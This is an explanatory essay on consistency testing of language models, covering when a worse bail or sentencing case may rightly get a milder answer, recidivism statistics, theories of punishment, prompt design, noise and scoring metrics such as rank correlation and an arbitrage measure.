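| Injury to a victim of sexual abuse | Serious; in between; permanent or life-threatening | Adds 2; 3; 4 |
| Fault in involuntary manslaughter | Criminal negligence; recklessness | 12; 18 |

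Weight can rank two cases only if both involve the same drug in the same form. The guidelines put 36 kg of fentanyl, 90 kg of heroin and 450 kg of cocaine at the same level, but these equivalences are policy choices, and a model's judgments could reasonably differ from them. Purity also affects the level. A trafficker with 20 kg of a mixture containing methamphetamine is at level 36, while one with 5 kg of the pure drug is at level 38. A tester who recorded only the weights would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

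When comparing cases by the amount of money lost, the tester also has to hold the sentencing date fixed, as with forecasts. The Commission raised its loss thresholds because a dollar in 2014 bought as much as $1.36 in 2025. Unless Congress intervenes, the new thresholds take effect on 1 November 2026, raising the lowest from $6,500 to $9,000. A judge would then add two offense levels for an $8,000 loss when sentencing in October 2026, but none for an $8,500 loss in December.

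### An official order in two directions

Federal judges combine the offence level with the defendant's record in a single grid. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) has 43 rows for the offence level and six columns for the criminal history category, which runs from I (no more than one point) to VI (13 points or more). Each cell holds a range in months of imprisonment. The 2026 amendments leave the grid unchanged. These are the ranges for six offence levels in three of the columns:

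| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4–10 | 8–14 | 21–27 |
| 10 | 6–12 | 10–16 | 24–30 |
| 12 | 10–16 | 15–21 | 30–37 |
| 14 | 15–21 | 21–27 | 37–46 |
| 15 | 18–24 | 24–30 | 41–51 |
| 16 | 21–27 | 27–33 | 46–57 |

The full grid passes a monotonicity check. Among its 467 pairs of neighbouring cells, counted across and down, the range rises towards the worse case in 400, stays the same in 67, and never falls. The ties are at the two ends, where the range is 0–6 months for many minor offences and 360 months to life, or life, for the most serious. Because of these ties, the Commission's table would fail a strict check, which requires the range to rise at every step.

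The grid also ranks cases that dominance leaves unranked. The range 21–27 months appears once in every column, from level 16 in category I down to level 9 in category VI, so the Commission has in effect decided that the worst record adds as much as seven offence levels at that point. The grid ranks defendants like B and C in the same way. If A is at level 10 in category I, his range is 6–12 months. B, at the same level but in category III, gets 10–16, and C, at level 14 in category I, gets 15–21. A commission that cared more about records could have put B above C without contradicting itself, so a tester who used the grid to rank B and C would be checking whether the model shares the Commission's priorities.

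A higher offense level can lead to a shorter sentence even where the ranges are in order. In category I, a judge can impose 12 months at level 10 and 8 months at level 11, where the range is 8–14 months. Judges must also consider factors outside the grid and may depart from its range.

### Reasons for requiring the order

A tester who counts a reversal as an error needs a reason why worse cases should never get milder treatment. Wang and Gupta treat this kind of requirement as an ethical rule. Their examples include the rules that fines should be larger for exceeding the speed limit by more, and that first-time offenders should not be punished more harshly than repeat offenders. They call these rules "deontological" because they govern how a model responds to each person, regardless of the overall results.

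Wang and Gupta show how easily a model can break a monotonicity rule. They trained a neural network on 19,064 examples to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. Among applicants with an admission test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. Sparse data may explain the reversal, but Wang and Gupta note that accurate data could produce one too. If a large university gave every student a 2.7, for example, that grade might come to predict success. The prediction would then be sound, but marking an applicant down for better grades would still be unfair. They also trained a different type of model that could not break the rule, and it was about as accurate on new cases (94.97%, against 94.89% for the network).

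This supports enforcing a norm that people already hold, but doesn't explain why they should hold it. Theories of punishment offer two explanations. For the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, punishment expresses blame, so a court that punishes the lesser of two crimes more severely blames the wrong person more. His principle of ordinal proportionality requires more severe punishments for more serious crimes and equal punishments for equally serious ones. Like a monotonicity check, it can show that a pair of sentences is wrong without showing how long either should have been.

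Ordinal proportionality supports ranking cases by charge more strongly than ranking them by criminal record. Von Hirsch would give first offenders a discount that shrinks as they reoffend. Once the discount is gone, further convictions add little. A weak order, which permits ties, allows for that. Bail is harder to justify on these grounds because the court has not yet convicted the defendant of the current charge and so cannot yet blame him for it.

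The other explanation is marginal deterrence. Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same punishment, nothing discourages people from committing the worse one when they gain more from it. The economist George Stigler made the same point in 1970, writing that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. This argument requires a strictly heavier penalty for the worse crime. A monotonicity check would pass a law that punishes both thefts equally, because it only requires that the worse crime not get a lighter penalty. The argument also depends on people knowing the penalties in advance, so it is a weaker reason to require stricter bail decisions in worse cases.

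#### Precedent

Theories of precedent give the bail check its best support because they do not depend on what punishment is for. Lawyers argue *a fortiori* when they reason that what held in a weaker case must hold in a stronger one. The philosopher John Horty built a model of precedent on this idea, and *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out the model formally. A case is a set of factors, each favouring either the plaintiff or the defendant. In Horty's "result model", a court must find for the plaintiff if an earlier court did so in a case that was no stronger, meaning that the new case has every pro-plaintiff factor of the old one and no pro-defendant factor that the old one lacked. This is dominance for yes-or-no facts, except that it also covers identical cases.

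Suppose a plaintiff won with factors π₁ and π₃ on her side and δ₁ and δ₃ against her. A later plaintiff with π₁, π₂ and π₃ on her side and only δ₁ against her must also win. But a court can find against a plaintiff who has only π₂ on her side and δ₁ and δ₃ against her, because her case lacks both factors that helped the first plaintiff.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows that if courts break the rule, one past decision may require a new case to go to the plaintiff while another requires it to go to the defendant. The same thing happens with bail. Suppose a model refuses bail to A, who has one conviction, and grants it to B, who faces the same charge and has three. A third defendant with that charge and two convictions has a worse record than A, so the model should refuse him bail, but a better record than B, so it should release him. Human courts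 can sometimes explain such a conflict, perhaps because a later court overruled an earlier one, but there is no such explanation when one model makes both decisions under the same instructions.

The argument still depends on everyone agreeing which side each factor favours. Someone who disputes that an extra conviction always counts against bail would reject this ranking of cases.

Horty also describes a "reason model", in which the judge names the factors that were enough to decide the case. If the plaintiff's factor π₁ alone was enough to outweigh the defendant's factors δ₁ and δ₃, then a later plaintiff with π₁ but not π₃ must win against the same opposing factors, even though her case is weaker. A tester could adapt this by asking a model which facts justified its refusal of bail, then giving it other cases with those facts and no new ones in the defendant's favour. This would test pairs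 of cases that dominance cannot rank. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so a failure might show only that the explanation was wrong.

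## When a worse record may rightly bring a milder decision

The same fact can make a defendant more likely to reoffend and reduce the punishment he deserves. Homelessness is an example. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Proven reoffending statistics* (2026) for England and Wales, 76.0% of adults who left custody in early 2024 with no home to go to committed an offence within a year that led to a conviction or caution, compared with 36.4% of those with settled housing. A model that predicts crime should therefore rate a homeless man as the higher risk. Few people would say that he deserves a harsher sentence for being homeless, and some judges would be more lenient because of it.

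Fluri and colleagues had a similar difference in mind when they asked about bail instead of reoffending, because an extra crime might lower the risk of reoffending once a record passed some point. They also tried the older question, about reoffending within two years, and saw "qualitatively similar inconsistencies". That result depends on their stated assumption that the true risk rises with the number and severity of a person's past crimes. If the assumption is false, some of the answers they counted as inconsistent may have been good predictions.

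Asking about bail only partly removes the problem. In the United States, a judge deciding on bail mainly predicts whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will endanger anyone in the meantime. If an extra conviction lowered the risk, a judge who cared only about risk would have a reason to release the man with the longer record. A tester can therefore treat the bail relation as a strict rule only by also accepting the norm that nobody should benefit from another crime, which statistics cannot confirm.

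### Whether risk rises with the record

The official figures mostly support the assumption that people with more past crimes are more likely to reoffend. In the English and Welsh data, the reoffending rate for adults rose with the number of previous offences, from 7.4% for those with none to 48.3% for those with 11 or more. For children it rose from 16.6% to 70.8%. However, the top group has no upper limit and contains 40% of the adults, so the rate could fall between, say, the thirtieth offence and the fortieth without the figures showing it. People with long records also differ from first offenders in other ways, and a rising group average does not guarantee a rise for each individual.

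The data give much less support to the assumption about severity. Adults convicted of theft had the highest reoffending rate of any offence type, at 59.7%. Public order offences came next at 31.3%, so the rates for robbery and for violence against the person were at most a little over half the rate for theft. Among children, sexual offences had the lowest rate, at 10.0%, compared with 44.1% for theft.

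Reoffending rates show a similar pattern by sentence length, which is a rough guide to how serious the crime was. In the Ministry's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026), 68.2% of adults released from sentences of less than twelve months reoffended, compared with 22.9% of those released from longer ones. The Ministry warns against using these rates to compare how well sentences work, because they do not adjust for differences between the offenders. Whatever the cause of the difference, a forecaster who knows only the sentence length should still give the person with the short sentence the higher risk.

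So people convicted of serious crimes, as a group, reoffend less than people convicted of theft. But violence against the person is a broad category that includes both murder and much less serious assaults, so its reoffending rate is not the rate for murderers. The figures also count any new offence, and 41.1% of the adults' new offences were thefts. A violent man could therefore be less likely than a thief to reoffend at all but more likely to commit a violent crime.

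This matters for the bail study, which switches charges between misdemeanour and felony. If a tester changed a small theft to a robbery and asked how likely the defendant was to reoffend, a lower estimate for the robbery would be consistent with the English figures.

Reoffending does not rise or fall steadily with age either. The rate was highest for people aged 35 to 39 (33.9%), followed by children aged 10 to 14 (32.7%), and it fell with age after the late thirties. A tester who assumed that the younger of two defendants is always the higher risk would wrongly rank the average 25-year-old as a higher risk than the average 37-year-old.

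#### Time since the last conviction

The risk of a new arrest falls sharply as time passes without one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) reports that police arrested about 66% of the released prisoners within three years and 82% within ten. So out of every 100 prisoners, 34 went three years without an arrest, and police arrested 16 of those 34 (47%) over the next seven years. Spread evenly over each period, the chance of a first arrest after release falls from about 30% a year in the first three years to about 9% a year in the next seven. The share of all the released prisoners whom police arrested in a given year, including people already arrested since their release, fell more slowly, from 43% in the first year to 22% in the tenth.

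A man with two convictions from twenty years ago may be a lower risk than a man of the same age whose only conviction was last month. The bail prompt gives the number of convictions but not their dates, so a tester who asks about risk should list the dates as well. If the worse record includes every conviction in the milder one, the time since the last conviction can't be longer in the worse record.

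Even with dates, the averages describe groups. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center, which studies the legal effects of having a record, cautions against predicting what a specific person will do from general research such as a RAND study of how risk declines over time. A relation based on these averages is therefore soft, even when the groups are large.

### Exceptions that the law creates

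If an offence has a maximum sentence of five years and a model gives five years for a $2 million fraud, it can give no more for a $3 million fraud. This tie does not violate a weak order, but the tester learns little from it and would do better to choose cases further from the limit. Mandatory minimums also create ties, at the lower end. A maximum can cause a reversal if the charges differ. If prosecutors charge the larger fraud under a law with a five-year maximum and the smaller one under a law with a twenty-year maximum, a judge may have to give the larger fraud the shorter sentence. Using the same charge in both cases prevents this.

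#### A harmful fact that brings a helpful one with it

Suppose the original defendant has one conviction, and the tester writes a harsher version in which he has two and "came to court on every date in both cases". The second conviction counts against him, but the attendance record is good evidence that he will return to court, which is much of what a bail judge wants to know. Because the new case is worse in one respect and better in another, dominance no longer ranks the two. Likewise, if the tester changes drug possession to drug dealing and adds that a gang had threatened the defendant's family, a judge could reasonably treat the dealing more leniently.

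The tester can remove the extra detail or put it in both versions. This is easy in the bail study's format, where each fact has its own slot. It is harder when a language model writes the harsher case as a story, since the model may add a motive or an excuse to make the story believable.

#### Custody or supervision in another case

A defendant with a second open case may already be in jail because of it. The judge in the first case might grant bail without much thought, since the defendant will stay in jail anyway. A man on probation with an electronic tag has a longer record than a man with no earlier case, but a court may be more willing to release him because officers are already watching him. Judges also consider the total time to be served when sentencing, so a man already serving ten years may get a short extra term, or one that runs at the same time, for a crime that would have brought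 someone else two years.

Custody affects predictions as well. If the question is whether a person will commit another crime within two years, a murder charge may rightly lower the probability, because he will probably spend those two years locked up. The tester should ask how likely he is to commit another crime if the court releases him today, and use the same condition in both questions.

The prompt in the bail study contained no information about other open cases or supervision, and it instructed the model to reason "solely from the information provided", so these exceptions do not excuse the model's violations there. They matter more for tests based on full court files.

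#### A different procedure

A more serious charge can also move a case to a different court or a different kind of hearing. If a county keeps people on minor charges in jail until they pay a fixed $500, but brings people on felony charges before a judge who can release them without payment, a man with no money could get home sooner with the felony charge. Similarly, if a treatment programme accepts only people with at least three convictions, a third conviction might lead to treatment when a second would have led to jail. Each court may treat its own cases in a sensible order, so the reversal appears only when cases are compared across courts.

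A model that has learned how such a county works might predict the reversal correctly. Marking that prediction as a violation would be a mistake, but objecting would be reasonable if the model recommended the same result as fair. The tester can rule out the exception by stating that the same judge hears both cases and has the same options in each.

### Whether prior convictions should count at all

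Most of these exceptions leave in place the idea, which courts generally accept, that a prior conviction counts against a defendant, or at least does not help him. Von Hirsch notes in *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing* that most penal systems punish first offenders less than people with a record. Lawyers call the extra punishment the recidivist premium. Lewis (2021) reports in *The Paradox of Recidivism* that prior convictions make sentences six times as long on average in US states with sentencing guidelines.

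Legal theorists disagree about whether the premium is fair, and its defenders disagree about how it should change with each conviction. The invented sentences below, in months, show how four views might treat a person who commits the same theft four times.

| View | First theft | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence every time | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Progressive loss of mitigation | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
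| Cumulative principle | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Discount for repeat offenders | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Under progressive loss of mitigation, first offenders get a discount that shrinks with further convictions, while under the cumulative principle every conviction adds to the sentence. A weak order allows every row except the last, so the check permits both a premium for a worse record and equal sentences, but not a discount for a worse record.

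#### The case for a premium

One defence is that the repeat offender is more to blame. Lewis (2011), in *Recidivism, Retributivism, and the Labor Market*, quotes the US federal guidelines, which state that a defendant with a record is "more culpable than a first offender". This is hard to explain, since he has already served his sentence for the earlier crime. *Play Fair with Recidivists* (2012) answers that reoffending is a kind of offence in addition to the new crime. It builds on the legal scholar Youngjae Lee's idea of "recidivism as omission". Lee holds that a convicted person has a duty to arrange his life so that he doesn't offend again, and that he breaches it by reoffending. The paper bases this duty on a view of criminal law as a cooperative practice, in which each person owes it to the others to keep the rules.

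Leniency for first offenders also has a practical defence. Conversable Economist's *Does Leniency for First Offenders Pay Off* (2026) discusses evidence on leniency for people facing a first, non-violent charge, and adds that such leniency lets courts focus their limited resources on repeat offenders and violent crime. This supports treating first offenders more mildly whether or not they are less to blame, but it gives no reason to treat a tenth conviction more harshly than a ninth.

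#### The case for a discount

In *The Paradox of Recidivism*, Lewis argues that judges and sentencing commissions should give repeat offenders shorter sentences instead of a premium, because of the legal penalties that follow a conviction and the social conditions those penalties create. He accepts that this conclusion is counterintuitive and politically unpopular, but says it follows from fairly ordinary moral premises.

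Petersen, in *Less for Recidivists*, sets out a similar argument for retributivists, who believe that punishment should match what an offender deserves. It has three premises:

1. If repeat offenders are less to blame than first offenders, retributivists have a reason to punish them less.
2. Repeat offenders are less to blame if, unlike first offenders, they lack enough good opportunities to live without crime.
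3. Some repeat offenders lack those opportunities because of their earlier punishment.

To support the third premise, Petersen lists what a person may lose after a conviction in the United States, including many public jobs, public housing, student loans, a driving licence and the right to vote. Prison may also leave the person with less education and more criminal contacts. Petersen concludes only that there is a reason to punish some repeat offenders less than some first offenders, and leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it.

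One objection is that many people with a record stay out of trouble, so they must have the opportunity to do so. Petersen cites evidence that about 70% of first offenders have no new conviction two years after release, though other studies put the share at only about 30% after three years. He answers that people who reoffend have usually had the longest first sentences, and so have lost the most. He adds that we praise former prisoners for giving up crime, which would make little sense if it were easy.

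Another reply is that the damage should be repaired instead of shortening later sentences. If the law stopped barring people with a record from jobs and housing, the case for a discount would weaken. Petersen agrees that some of these bars are unjustified, but thinks stigma would remain and that some bars are right, such as keeping people convicted of violence against children out of childcare. Lewis ties his conclusion to current law and policy, so this reply is more about what should change first than whether he is right today.

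The objection Petersen takes most seriously is that an offender's blame for later crimes can come from his first. If a man freely takes a pill that he knows will make him commit a violent crime tomorrow, he is to blame for that crime, even though he cannot stop himself by then. In the same way, a first offender who knew that a conviction would narrow his choices is to blame for what he does later. Petersen replies that few first offenders know how much they will lose or how prison will affect them. Critics can answer that a repeat offender at least knows more about the harm and the penalties than he did the first time. Petersen accepts that this may be true, but points out that the offender learned this through the same punishment that took away his opportunities.

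The tracing objection seems strongest for someone facing a third conviction, because he has already seen the consequences of having a record. Petersen's reply is therefore more convincing for a second conviction than for a fifth, though a person's opportunities may also shrink with each conviction.

Other proposals would weaken the link between record and sentence without reversing it. The Sentencing Project's *Re-Punished for the Past* (2026) builds on a proposal by the law professor Michael Tonry that a person's record should account for no more than a third of the sentence. It also proposes leaving crimes committed before age 18 out of record scores. Both changes would produce more ties, which a weak order allows. Bowers's *What If Nothing Works* (2021) goes further than Lewis for some minor crimes. It proposes "crime licenses" that would protect certain repeat offenders from arrest, prosecution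 and punishment where rising sentences have failed to deter them. Under this scheme, a long record of minor offences could rightly bring no penalty when a shorter record brought one.

#### What the dispute means for a tester

Lewis and Petersen write about sentencing, so their arguments don't apply directly to bail. They also don't apply to pairs in which only the seriousness of the crime changes. But if a model's output is a milder sentence for a man with more convictions, and the stated reason is that his record had kept him from getting work, that is a reason some legal scholars accept.

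A tester can avoid the dispute by comparing three cases. Suppose a model refuses bail to a man with one conviction, grants it when he has two, and refuses it again when he has three, with everything else the same. A premium cannot produce that pattern, and neither can a discount or a rule that ignores the record. Fluri and colleagues worried that risk might rise to a single peak and then fall, but that cannot produce the pattern either, because a judge who refuses bail above a fixed level of risk would then refuse it over one unbroken range of conviction counts. The opposite pattern, in which the model grants bail at one conviction, refuses it at two and grants it at three, does fit a risk that rises and then falls, so it is weaker evidence of a mistake.

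### Hard, soft or unusable

Before using a relation, a tester can class it by working through four steps:

1. Decide whether the question asks what a court should do or what a person will do.
2. Put the two cases side by side and confirm that only the intended fact differs.
3. Try to describe a competent judge, or find a set of statistics, for which the worse case rightly gets the milder answer.
4. If there is such an exception, reword the cases to exclude it and return to step 2.

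If no exceptions remain, the relation is hard. If the remaining exceptions are rare or few people accept them, the relation is soft, and a person should review each violation. If the exceptions are common, the relation is unusable.

**Stealing $30,000 or $60,000.** Two men with no record plead guilty before the same judge to stealing from their employers under the same law. One took $30,000 and the other $60,000, and each knew how much he was taking. The dispute about prior convictions is irrelevant because neither man has any, and a maximum penalty could make their sentences equal but could not reverse their order. It is difficult to think of a reason to give the man who took $60,000 the shorter sentence. The rule that stealing more should not bring a shorter sentence is therefore a hard relation here, meaning that it rests on a norm almost everyone accepts.

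A man asks for bail, and the tester adds a second conviction to his record. The tester can remove most of the exceptions by including dates, a shared list of earlier convictions and a statement that he has no other open cases. Two exceptions remain. Risk might fall after some number of crimes, though the English figures make this unlikely at such low numbers, and some may hold that a record should not count against him. Fluri and colleagues treat this relation as hard. It is safer to call it soft unless the prompt also tells the model that a longer record never favours release, in which case a violation breaks the model's instructions.

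**Theft or robbery.** Two men have the same age and record, but one is charged with shoplifting and the other with armed robbery. The model estimates how likely each is to commit any crime within two years if the court releases him today. In the English figures, people convicted of theft reoffend at nearly twice the rate of people convicted of robbery, or more. A relation that requires a higher probability for the man charged with robbery is therefore unusable, and rewording doesn't fix it. The reverse relation would be soft at best, because the groups behind those figures differ in age and record, unlike these two men. To test predictions of reoffending, the tester can keep the charge the same and add a recent, dated conviction to one man's record. This relation is also soft, but the figures support it.

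## Asking the model and scoring its answers

Even with a sound set of ranked questions, how a tester asks them and scores the answers can change the result a great deal. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. Some ranges contained others, so the probabilities had to be consistent with one another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often gave conflicting answers when they asked 14 such questions in separate sessions, but the conflicts almost disappeared when they put all 14 in one prompt.

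### Separate sessions or one prompt

If a model gets a whole series in one prompt, it can adjust its answers to fit the order. The test then measures whether the model can keep to an order given in the prompt, but not whether people who each ask one question would get ordered answers. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions as their standard method because real questions often come from different users with no shared context. Bail decisions are similar because a court considers one defendant at a time and doesn't see variations of the same case.

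*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asks related forecasting questions both in a shared prompt and in separate sessions, and describes consistency within a single chat as the weaker requirement. A violation in a shared prompt is therefore more serious than one across separate sessions, and a pass is weaker evidence of consistency.

Grouping only some of the questions in a prompt can lower or raise inconsistency. In the stock experiment, it fell when each prompt contained a question and its opposite, and rose when each contained two questions, neither of which implied the other. A tester who batches questions to save money may therefore change the result.

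Andrews and Sarkar added short irrelevant notes to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers less consistent, even though every question in a set carried the same note. The largest increases in inconsistency came from a note that guessed a probability of 70% and one that expressed optimism about the stock. A tester should keep such remarks out. If the model can search the web, the tester should also give it the same documents each time, since two sessions might otherwise find different news.

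### Repeating each question

Most language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Fluri and colleagues asked each forecasting question three times at temperature 0, where OpenAI's models still varied a little, and six times at 0.5. They then took the median. Andrews and Sarkar could not set the temperature for the Claude and GPT-5.6 models they tested. A tester can find out how much such models' answers vary only by repeating the questions.

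Several recent papers collect five answers to each question. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) averages five answers, each from a fresh context. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares single answers with medians of five on 965 questions. Both methods showed a similar overall pattern, but the medians were generally more accurate and changed the ranking of some models.

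Averaging repeated answers can remove only the inconsistency caused by random variation. In the stock experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so the same conflicts recurred and averaging made only a modest difference.

Figures on a model's stability can also make the noise in its answers seem smaller than it is. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that about 96% of the variance in its model's forecasts was between different survey responses, which leaves about 4% between repeated calls for the same response. Suppose a model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across all the questions in a test. If 4% of the variance is noise, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, which may be as large as the gap between the model's probabilities for two neighbouring deadlines.

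Taking a median also changes what the tester measures. Users who ask once and act on the answer are still exposed to the noise, so the tester should report how often single answers break the order as well as how often medians do. Fluri and colleagues argue that it is fair to count random answers as inconsistent when the stakes are high.

### Reading the answers

A program usually has to extract the answer from a longer response. Fluri and colleagues told the models to consider several views and put the final number on the last line after a fixed label. If the last line held no valid answer, they dropped the response and took the median of the rest. For models that reasoned before answering, Paleka and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the probability because they were concerned that forcing the first model into a strict format might make its reasoning worse.

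An extraction error can look like a violation. If a response ends with "a 5% chance of failure, so 95%" and the program extracts the 5 instead of the 95, the answer will seem far out of order. The tester should read the full responses behind the violations and a sample of the passes, since such errors can also hide a violation.

Rounding has a less obvious effect. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%. In a check that requires equal answers, rounding alone can create a difference of 5 points. It cannot create a reversal in a monotonicity check if the model rounds every answer to the nearest 5%, because rounding never moves a lower number past a higher one. But it can hide a reversal or enlarge one:

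- Forecasts of 27% for the narrower event and 23% for the wider one both become 25%, and the check passes.
- Forecasts of 23% and 22% become 25% and 20%, so a reversal of one point becomes a reversal of five.

If a model rounds only some of its answers, the rounding alone can create a reversal. For example, it might round 13% for the narrower event up to 15% but leave 14% for the wider event unrounded.

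#### "Undecided" and refusals

The bail study prompted the model to answer yes or no, but some responses left the matter undecided or up to the judge. How a tester ranks these responses can greatly change the number of violations. Fluri and colleagues, who ranked undecided above no, counted violations for 78 of the 1,560 defendants at temperature 0, but only 10 of those involved a switch between yes and no.

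A tester could instead rank "undecided" equal to "no", because a defendant stays in jail until someone orders his release. If a worse record changed the answer from "no" to "undecided", the model would then pass, but a change from "undecided" to "yes" would still fail. Either ranking is defensible, but the tester should choose one before seeing the answers and report how many violations depend on that choice.

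A reply that declines to answer, perhaps because bail is a matter for a court, can't be scored. Dropping these replies is safe only if the refusals are unrelated to the facts of the case. If a model declines most questions about felony charges and answers only those where the defendant seems harmless, the remaining answers will make it look lenient towards felonies. Repeating the question until the model answers, as Andrews and Sarkar did after refusals and errors, carries a similar risk. The tester can report refusals separately and calculate the violation rate twice, once assuming that every missing answer would have kept the order and once assuming that every one would have broken it.

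### How often noise alone reverses two answers

Suppose a model's forecasts for a later deadline average 5 points higher than its forecasts for an earlier one, which is the correct order. Each answer also has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between a later-deadline answer and an earlier-deadline answer then averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The answers are in the wrong order when this difference is below zero, which happens about 24% of the time. If the averages were equal, it would happen half the time.

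| Gap between the model's average answers | Reversals, one answer to each question | Reversals, average of five answers to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points | 24% | 6% |
| 10 points | 8% | 0.1% |

Averaging makes reversals much less frequent when there is a real gap, but only makes them smaller when there isn't. The tester can also choose questions that are further apart, though this makes the order easier for a model to keep.

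Noise is more likely to cause a reversal in a longer series. If a model's average answers to five questions are all equal, and no two individual answers tie, only one of the 120 possible orders has no reversal. More than 99% of such series will therefore contain a reversal, even though the averages satisfy the weak order.

#### Asking the same question again

Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of noise on another of their checks, in which four wordings of a question should get the same probability. They call a violation "strong" if it scores above 0.2, which here means that the highest and lowest answers differ by more than 20 percentage points. With GPT-3.5-turbo, around 30% of the questions produced a strong violation. When they asked the same wording four times instead, only 6% did. Random variation could therefore explain about a fifth of the strong violations, and most of the rest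 came from the change in wording.

This control does not show whether noise explains violations in monotonicity checks, because it covers one model and a check that requires equal answers, and its threshold ignores the small differences that noise is most likely to produce. A closer control would ask one question five times, label the answers as if they were for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and score them like a real series, so that every violation came from noise. Real series should score better than this, because the correct answers usually differ between years. If they score worse, noise alone does not explain their violations.

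To check a single suspicious pair, the tester can ask each question ten times and compare the average answers. With the errors in the example above, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the averages are still in the wrong order by 5 points, noise is an unlikely cause, since it would produce a reversal that large in only about 1% of pairs whose true averages are equal.

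Repeated answers also give a range for each year, and a tester can check the order of these ranges more or less strictly. The loosest test requires only that some set of values, one from each range, keeps the order. Fluri and colleagues found a series of GPT-4 forecasts that failed even this. The strictest test requires both ends of the range to keep the order. In their example, a model predicts a sprint record of 9.50 to 9.55 seconds for 2025 and 9.45 to 9.58 seconds for 2030. These ranges fail the strictest test because the upper end rises, but they pass the loosest because they contain falling pairs, such as 9.55 and 9.45. Fluri and colleagues compared medians, which is stricter than the loosest test and looser than the strictest.

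### Scores for a series of numbers

For their five-year series, Fluri and colleagues used a score based on Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the forecasts with the correct order. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Their violation score is:

(1 − ρ) / 2

The score runs from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a complete reversal, and a violation again counts as strong if the score is above 0.2. When all five forecasts differ, and d is the number of places a forecast is out of position, ρ = 1 − Σd²/20 and the score is Σd²/40. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts moves each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 0.05. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives 0.10, which is still below the threshold for a strong violation.

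The score depends only on ranks, so the size of the reversal doesn't affect it. The table compares the score with two simpler measures, the number of reversed pairs (out of ten) and the largest reversal. It uses invented forecasts of sprint records, in seconds, which should never rise.

| Forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 | Rank score | Reversed pairs | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
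| 9.55, 9.52, 9.53, 9.48, 9.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 9.55, 9.20, 9.54, 9.15, 9.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 9.40, 9.55, 9.52, 9.50, 9.45 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 9.50, 9.50, 9.50, 9.50, 9.51 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 9.50, 9.50, 9.50, 9.50, 9.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.50, 9.50, 9.50, 9.50, 9.50 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

A rise of 0.01 seconds gets the same rank score as a rise of 0.34 seconds, which would be absurd in sprinting. Both score far below the threshold for a strong violation, but a rise of 0.01 seconds at the end of an otherwise flat series scores 0.85.

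Rank correlation usually gives tied forecasts the average of their ranks, so a flat series with one change at the end has only two distinct ranks, and the direction of that change decides most of the score. Ties can also produce a score of 0.15 for a series that never rises and so contains no violation. If all the forecasts are equal, the rank correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of the ranks, which is zero. A constant series still satisfies a weak order, which allows ties, so a tester should count it as a pass. Leaving it out would raise the violation rate. The tester can report the number of constant series separately.

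The number of reversed pairs can also mislead, because one bad answer can produce several. In the series that starts at 9.40, a single low forecast for 2025 conflicts with all four later ones, making four reversed pairs. The largest reversal is easier to interpret, because at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong by half that amount or more. But its units differ between questions, such as seconds for one and climbers for another, so a tester has to rescale it before comparing them, perhaps as a percentage of the first forecast.

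### The arbitrage metric for probabilities

Paleka and colleagues score a model's probabilities by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The model's forecasts serve as the opening prices in a betting market, and the prices move as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p gains ln(p/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't.

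*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) has an example that suits the consequence check. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Call the forecast for the narrower event a and the forecast for the wider event b, so that a is 0.50 and b is 0.40. The trader moves both prices to the same value, p, somewhere between them. There are three possible outcomes:

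- Both events happen, and the trader gets ln(p/a) + ln(p/b).
- Neither happens, and the trader gets ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).
- Only the wider event happens, and the trader gets ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln(p/b).

To guarantee as much as possible, the trader picks the p that makes the first two profits equal:

p/(1 − p) = √( ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)) )

Putting this p back into either profit gives the arbitrage metric:

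V = −2 ln( √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) )

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of the same question, where only the first two outcomes are possible. For the formula to hold for a broken consequence check, the third outcome, in which only the wider event happens, must pay the trader at least as much as the other two. It does, because p is below a and above b, so the trader gains on both bets. In each of the other two outcomes, the trader gains on one bet and loses on the other. The trader could not do better by moving the two prices to different values, because for any given profit when both events happen, equal prices give the largest profit when neither happens.

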